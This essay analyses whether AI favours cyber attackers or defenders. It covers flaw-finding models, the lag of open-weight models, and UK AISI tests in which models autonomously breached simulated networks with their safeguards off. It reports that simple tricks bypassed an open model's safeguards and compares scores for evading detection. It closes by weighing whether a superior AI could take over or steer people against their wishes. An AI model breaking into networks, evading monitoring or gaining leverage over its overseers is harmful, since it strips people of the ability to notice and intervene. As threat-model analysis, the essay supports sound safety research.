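Nobody has solved chess, but programs easily beat the best humans at it. A player can win nearly every game without solving chess, as long as the opponent understands less of it. Markets and computer security are similar. Attackers and defenders may never find a complete solution, but one side can still beat the other badly and often.

A defender who adapts can lose by adapting too late. A fix that a hospital plans to install next week does not help against an attack today. Some attackers also need only one success, as the Binance theft showed. How much the stronger side can win depends on how much the weaker side has left unprotected and how fast it responds.

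### When both sides invest more

The offence-defence balance is how much an attacker must spend to succeed, compared with what a defender must spend to prevent it. If an army needs $3 million of forces to defeat one that cost $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that this ratio often changes as both sides spend more, so an attacker might need more or less than $6 million to defeat a force that cost $2 million.

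One of their illustrations is a border wall. A wall that covers half the border does little good because an attacker can go around it, so a complete wall is worth far more than twice as much. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and the German army exploited this gap in 1940.

Their model of software works in a similar way. A program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, each at random. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed. On average,

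usable flaws = A × (N − D) ÷ N,

where neither A nor D can exceed N. For a program with 100 flaws, the formula gives these results:

| Flaws the defender finds | Usable flaws if the attacker finds equally many | Usable flaws if the attacker finds twice as many (at most 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 18 |
| 30 | 21 | 42 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 80 | 16 | 20 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

When the attacker and defender each find only a few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so improving both sides' tools helps the attacker. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, the defender has already fixed most of what the attacker finds, and further improvement helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, and they find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. A small defending army has to leave parts of its front thinly held, where the attacker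 can mass its troops, but a large enough army can hold the whole front densely.

The last column shows how much an attacker gains from superior ability. If the defender finds half of the flaws or fewer, an attacker who is twice as good at searching as the defender has twice as many usable flaws as one who only matches the defender. Once the defender finds 90, the same superiority yields one extra flaw.

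Finding nearly every flaw protects a defender less if the attacker needs only one. Suppose a system has 100 flaws and each side has a 99% chance of finding any given flaw, independently of the other side. The attacker has a 63% chance of finding at least one that the defender missed. If both sides' chances of finding each flaw rise to 99.9%, the attacker's chance falls to about 10%.

The model assumes that the two sides find flaws independently and that nobody adds new ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the pattern still holds if the two sides tend to find the same flaws, and that this overlap favours the defender. They accept that the long-run advantage requires defenders to find most flaws faster than developers add new ones. The record of 2026 does not yet show defenders doing this.

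The model also assumes that finding a flaw is as good as fixing it. By November 2026, maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. If a defender found 90 flaws but fixed only 11, an attacker who also found 90 would still have about 80 that worked.

Both sides also search the same list of flaws. According to a plain-language article in War on the Rocks, the defender will eventually discover every vulnerability "that can be discovered". But the attacker may be able to discover more. If only the attacker's tools can detect ten of the 100 flaws, the attacker keeps those ten however much the defender spends. As the defender finds more flaws, an attacker loses most of the advantage that comes from speed, but keeps any that comes from finding new kinds of flaw. Mozilla reported that it had seen no flaw in Firefox beyond the reach of an elite human researcher,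 which is reassuring, though the report covers only one program and the models of early 2026.

In some contests the defender can never stop every attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a warship that fires missiles to stop incoming ones. Suppose each defensive missile destroys its target 80% of the time. If each side fires ten missiles, two get through on average, but if each fires 100, 20 get through, which may well sink the ship. Firing many more defensive missiles would eventually fail too, because they would interfere with each other.

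Biology may also favour the attacker. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) suggests that even a very capable protein-prediction model might not find a cure for a poison designed with a somewhat weaker model. The problem is worst when performance in a field nears its ceiling, because the leader then has little or no lead left to offset the attacker's advantage.

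Asking whether AI favours attack or defence in general is therefore a mistake. Even within computer security, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) expresses doubt that a single balance could be usefully defined, since it could refer to the damage attacks do, how difficult they are, or how often anyone is tempted to attack. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that any defensive advantage from higher spending depends on companies actually spending the money.

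### A lead of six or seven months

It matters a great deal who gets a better tool first. Suppose existing tools find 30 of a program's 100 flaws and a new one finds 80. The same formula gives:

| Who has the new tool | Usable flaws |
|---|---|
| Neither side | 21 |
| Only the defender | 6 |
| Both sides | 16 |
| Only the attacker | 56 |

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep their best models closed, which lets them choose who uses the strongest abilities and block some misuse. Anyone can download an open model and remove its safeguards. Defenders can therefore have the better tool to themselves roughly until an equally capable open model is released.

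Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, compares open and closed models on Epoch's index of cyber skills. The strongest open model, GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The index combines about fifteen benchmarks, which Epoch says mostly measure how well a model can build exploits. On Epoch's index of general ability, open models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months in 2026.

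The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gets similar results from its own tests, in which the lag is not growing. It put the lag at six to ten months for most of 2025 and four to seven in July 2026. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that an open model whose weights came out in November matched a closed model from June.

Anthropic used its lead to help defenders by at first giving only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before GLM-5.3 arrived with similar abilities about five months after the announcement. In Anthropic's tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.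 Anthropic competes with the company that makes GLM-5.3 and so has an interest in these results, but the safeguards of a downloadable model offer little protection in any case.

Five months was enough time to find a great many flaws but not to fix most of them. The defenders ended up between the first two rows of the table, with organisations that install updates slowly closer to the first.

The lead would work against defenders if whoever controlled the best closed model were hostile, or if the model acted against its developers. Everyone else would then have tools from half a year earlier, as in the last row. The lead could also be longer than published estimates, because they compare only publicly known models and a developer may have a stronger one it has not released.

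How large an advantage a six-month lead gives depends on how fast ability grows. If some measure of ability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as a rival six months behind, but if it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable.

### The two network tests

AISI tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must attack without human help. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average.

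The Last Ones was an easy target. AISI had deliberately built a weak route into it. It had no defensive software, nobody was watching it, and there was no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone gave it access, but that the test could not show how Mythos would do against strong defences.

AISI then spent five months building a harder network called Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. It had no planted route, and it had many standard protections, such as encrypted internal traffic and software that watches each computer for suspicious activity. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results:

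| Model | Successful runs | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 | 15.4 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | $429 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI did not publish a cost for Mythos in April, but Constantin gives a cost of about $85 for an Opus 4.6 run of the same maximum length on The Last Ones.

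Both Astra models carried out their own security research, forming and testing hypotheses about the network and building tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges.

Several conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists others. Nobody, human or AI, responded to alerts. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it did not work well in the simulation. The computers lacked updates from September onwards, and a misconfigured router let the models pose as computers inside the network and reach protected services directly.

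According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the models had no passwords but effectively started as if they had already broken in. AISI plans to test attacks from outside and from inside separately. The attack was harder in some ways, because the models had no internet access and the network had no real users to deceive. AISI thinks better supporting software or a bigger budget could improve the results.

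Zero Energy shows that a capable attacker can defeat a well-built defence cheaply and reliably if the defence does not respond. The network was complicated, but it did not change while the models attacked it, like the frozen copies of KataGo that attackers practised against. Sol, released in July, failed every time, though AISI says it might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. A few months of progress raised the success rate from zero to 100%.

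Such a sharp jump is less surprising in an attack with many steps. If a model has a 90% chance of completing each of 32 steps and gets one try at each, it completes the whole attack 3% of the time. At 99% per step, it does so 72% of the time.

Long attacks also give a security team more chances to notice them. A team with a 5% chance of spotting each of the 32 steps would spot at least one 81% of the time. It would also have to act quickly enough to stop the attack. A team that reacted within eight hours could interrupt a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra, but might be too late for the fastest one.

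Models seem to have improved less at staying hidden than at breaking in. Irregular, which tests AI models for security risks, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks and 52% on avoiding detection, compared with 94% and 51% for Sol. It also found that Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Evidently, either Zero Energy was less well protected than those targets or the extra access made the difference.

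Low costs let an attacker keep trying. If a security team stopped 99% of attacks, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts at $168 each would have a 63% chance of at least one success, for $16,800. Attempts against a single company would not be independent, because a competent team would learn from each failed attack and block the next one. Attacking 100 different companies once each would avoid much of that problem, unless the companies warned each other.

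### The dispute over a decisive advantage

Some writers think a large enough gap in ability would overwhelm any attempt to adapt. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a leading AI project could gain a decisive advantage if its system went from roughly human ability to far beyond it before rivals caught up. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence would defeat humanity, even though nobody can say how. They compare this to chess, where a novice can easily predict that a strong program will win without being able to predict its moves.

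They also compare people facing a superintelligence to Aztecs who met soldiers with firearms and could not have guessed what the weapons did. Adaptation works poorly against an attack the victims do not understand. In the model of software flaws, the equivalent is an attacker whose tools can find new kinds of flaw.

Their opponents think resources and access matter more than intelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. In their view, people get most of their power from technology rather than from their brains, and AI is one more technology that people can use. An attacking AI would then face people who have their own AI and nearly all the money, factories and legal authority.

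The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes a related argument in *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, a post on the blog The Intrinsic Perspective. Hoel imagines an AI 100 times more intelligent than a human at everything people do, then takes away some of its other advantages. With only a king and pawns, it loses at chess to an ordinary player. Hoel thinks a 30-second head start would probably let great human players beat it consistently at the strategy game StarCraft, because thinking faster does not make the game run faster. An AI trying to conquer the world would start with almost nothing, against opponents who already control all of it.

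Evidence from Go supports Hoel to some extent, since Shin Jin-seo needed a head start of only two stones to beat KataGo. But a handicap in Go lasts only until the better player makes up the difference, and from then on the better player stays ahead. Outside games, an agent that starts with little can earn money, acquire computers and recruit help. It may also start with more than Hoel assumes, because companies already give AI systems access to their code and internal tools.

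The Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire gives some support to both sides. A few hundred Spaniards brought down the empire, but they had many thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the population. Superior weapons alone would probably not have been enough. But the Spaniards did not need to arrive with an army of their own, because they could exploit divisions among the region's peoples.

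Hoel also asks how a superintelligence could conquer the world if it cannot predict next week's weather. Sotala (2016) argues in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that even if prediction has limits, people may be far from reaching them. In one large forecasting tournament, the best amateurs predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than other participants predicted events 100 days ahead. If ordinary people differ that much, machines might predict considerably better than the best of them. In 2026, however, the best AI forecasters were only about as accurate as human professionals.

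A superior agent might not need long-range forecasts. Sotala cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who describe poker and warfare as highly uncertain, but say the best moves still reliably improve the chance of success. A player who wins slightly more than half of many such contests can build a large lead, as Medallion did with its trades.

The defenders' best reply is that they can use AI too. If their AI resembles the attacker's, it will tend to find the same flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe's analysis suggests would help the defence. This works only if the defenders' AI is nearly as capable as the attacker's, is already in use, and does what the defenders want. Yudkowsky and Soares would most strongly dispute that the last condition can be met, because they think nobody knows how to make a superintelligence reliably share human aims.

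Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument about the systems of 2026. Several companies have models of similar ability, open models follow within a year, and an attacker still has to avoid being noticed. But their argument depends on the gap staying small. If AI began to improve itself so quickly that its ability doubled every month, rivals six months behind might be unable to respond in time. None of the tests so far involves a gap that large, so they do not settle whether it would be decisive.

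### Choosing the contest

The limits on prediction and adaptation apply within a particular contest, but a superior agent might choose a different contest or change the rules. It could attack a small supplier that has not updated its router instead of a well-defended bank, or make money by starting a company instead of trying to out-trade the Medallion fund. This is steering in the broad sense of pursuing any result the agent wants, not only a correct prediction.

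The objection is serious because most of the limits depend on a fixed list of moves, and the thief's tunnel was not on the guard's list. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's analysis, defenders eventually win by covering every way in, so an attacker who creates a new one faces no defence there at first. One of Hoel's readers makes a similar point about chaos, that people don't need to predict the weather if their plan works in any weather.

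But steering people is itself a responsive problem, because people may resist if they notice it. In 1979 and early 1980, the Hunt brothers of Texas bought so much silver that its price rose several times over, so they did not need to forecast the price. The New York exchange then used its authority over trading rules to restrict buying with borrowed money, the price collapsed, and the brothers lost a fortune.

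Steering therefore requires both intelligence and leverage, as Hardt and colleagues found for firms that make predictions. Google has leverage over shopping sites because it controls the search page, but a far more intelligent newcomer with no users would have none.

An agent may also have to experiment to learn how people will respond to something new, like a bank that wants to steer its applicants. Sotala notes that people become expert only where they get quick, clear feedback. Weather forecasters, who learn the next day whether they were right, perform better than intelligence analysts, who often don't get such feedback. A superior agent couldn't practise on a copy of society the way the attackers in Go practised on a copy of KataGo. It could learn from history, simulations and small trials, though the trials might reveal its plans.

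Many changes also take time, however quickly an agent thinks. Factories take months or years to build, and elections and court cases have their own schedules. During those delays, other people can notice what is happening, and those who control the rules can influence the outcome too. Mozilla did this when it made Firefox's templates unchangeable, which blocked a whole category of attack.

An intelligent agent could still succeed despite these requirements by earning money, persuading people to help, and being patient, gaining leverage over time. Each step gives people a chance to refuse or intervene, but they have to notice the chance and be willing to act.

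The limits protect people least when people hand over control voluntarily. Another of Hoel's readers thinks this is more likely than an AI fighting its way to power. People might let AI make more and more decisions because it makes them well, until they were as helpless without it as they would be without electricity. The AI would then have no adaptive opponent to outwit. If its aims turned out to differ from theirs, people could still respond as long as they had kept the ability to revoke its access and run things themselves.
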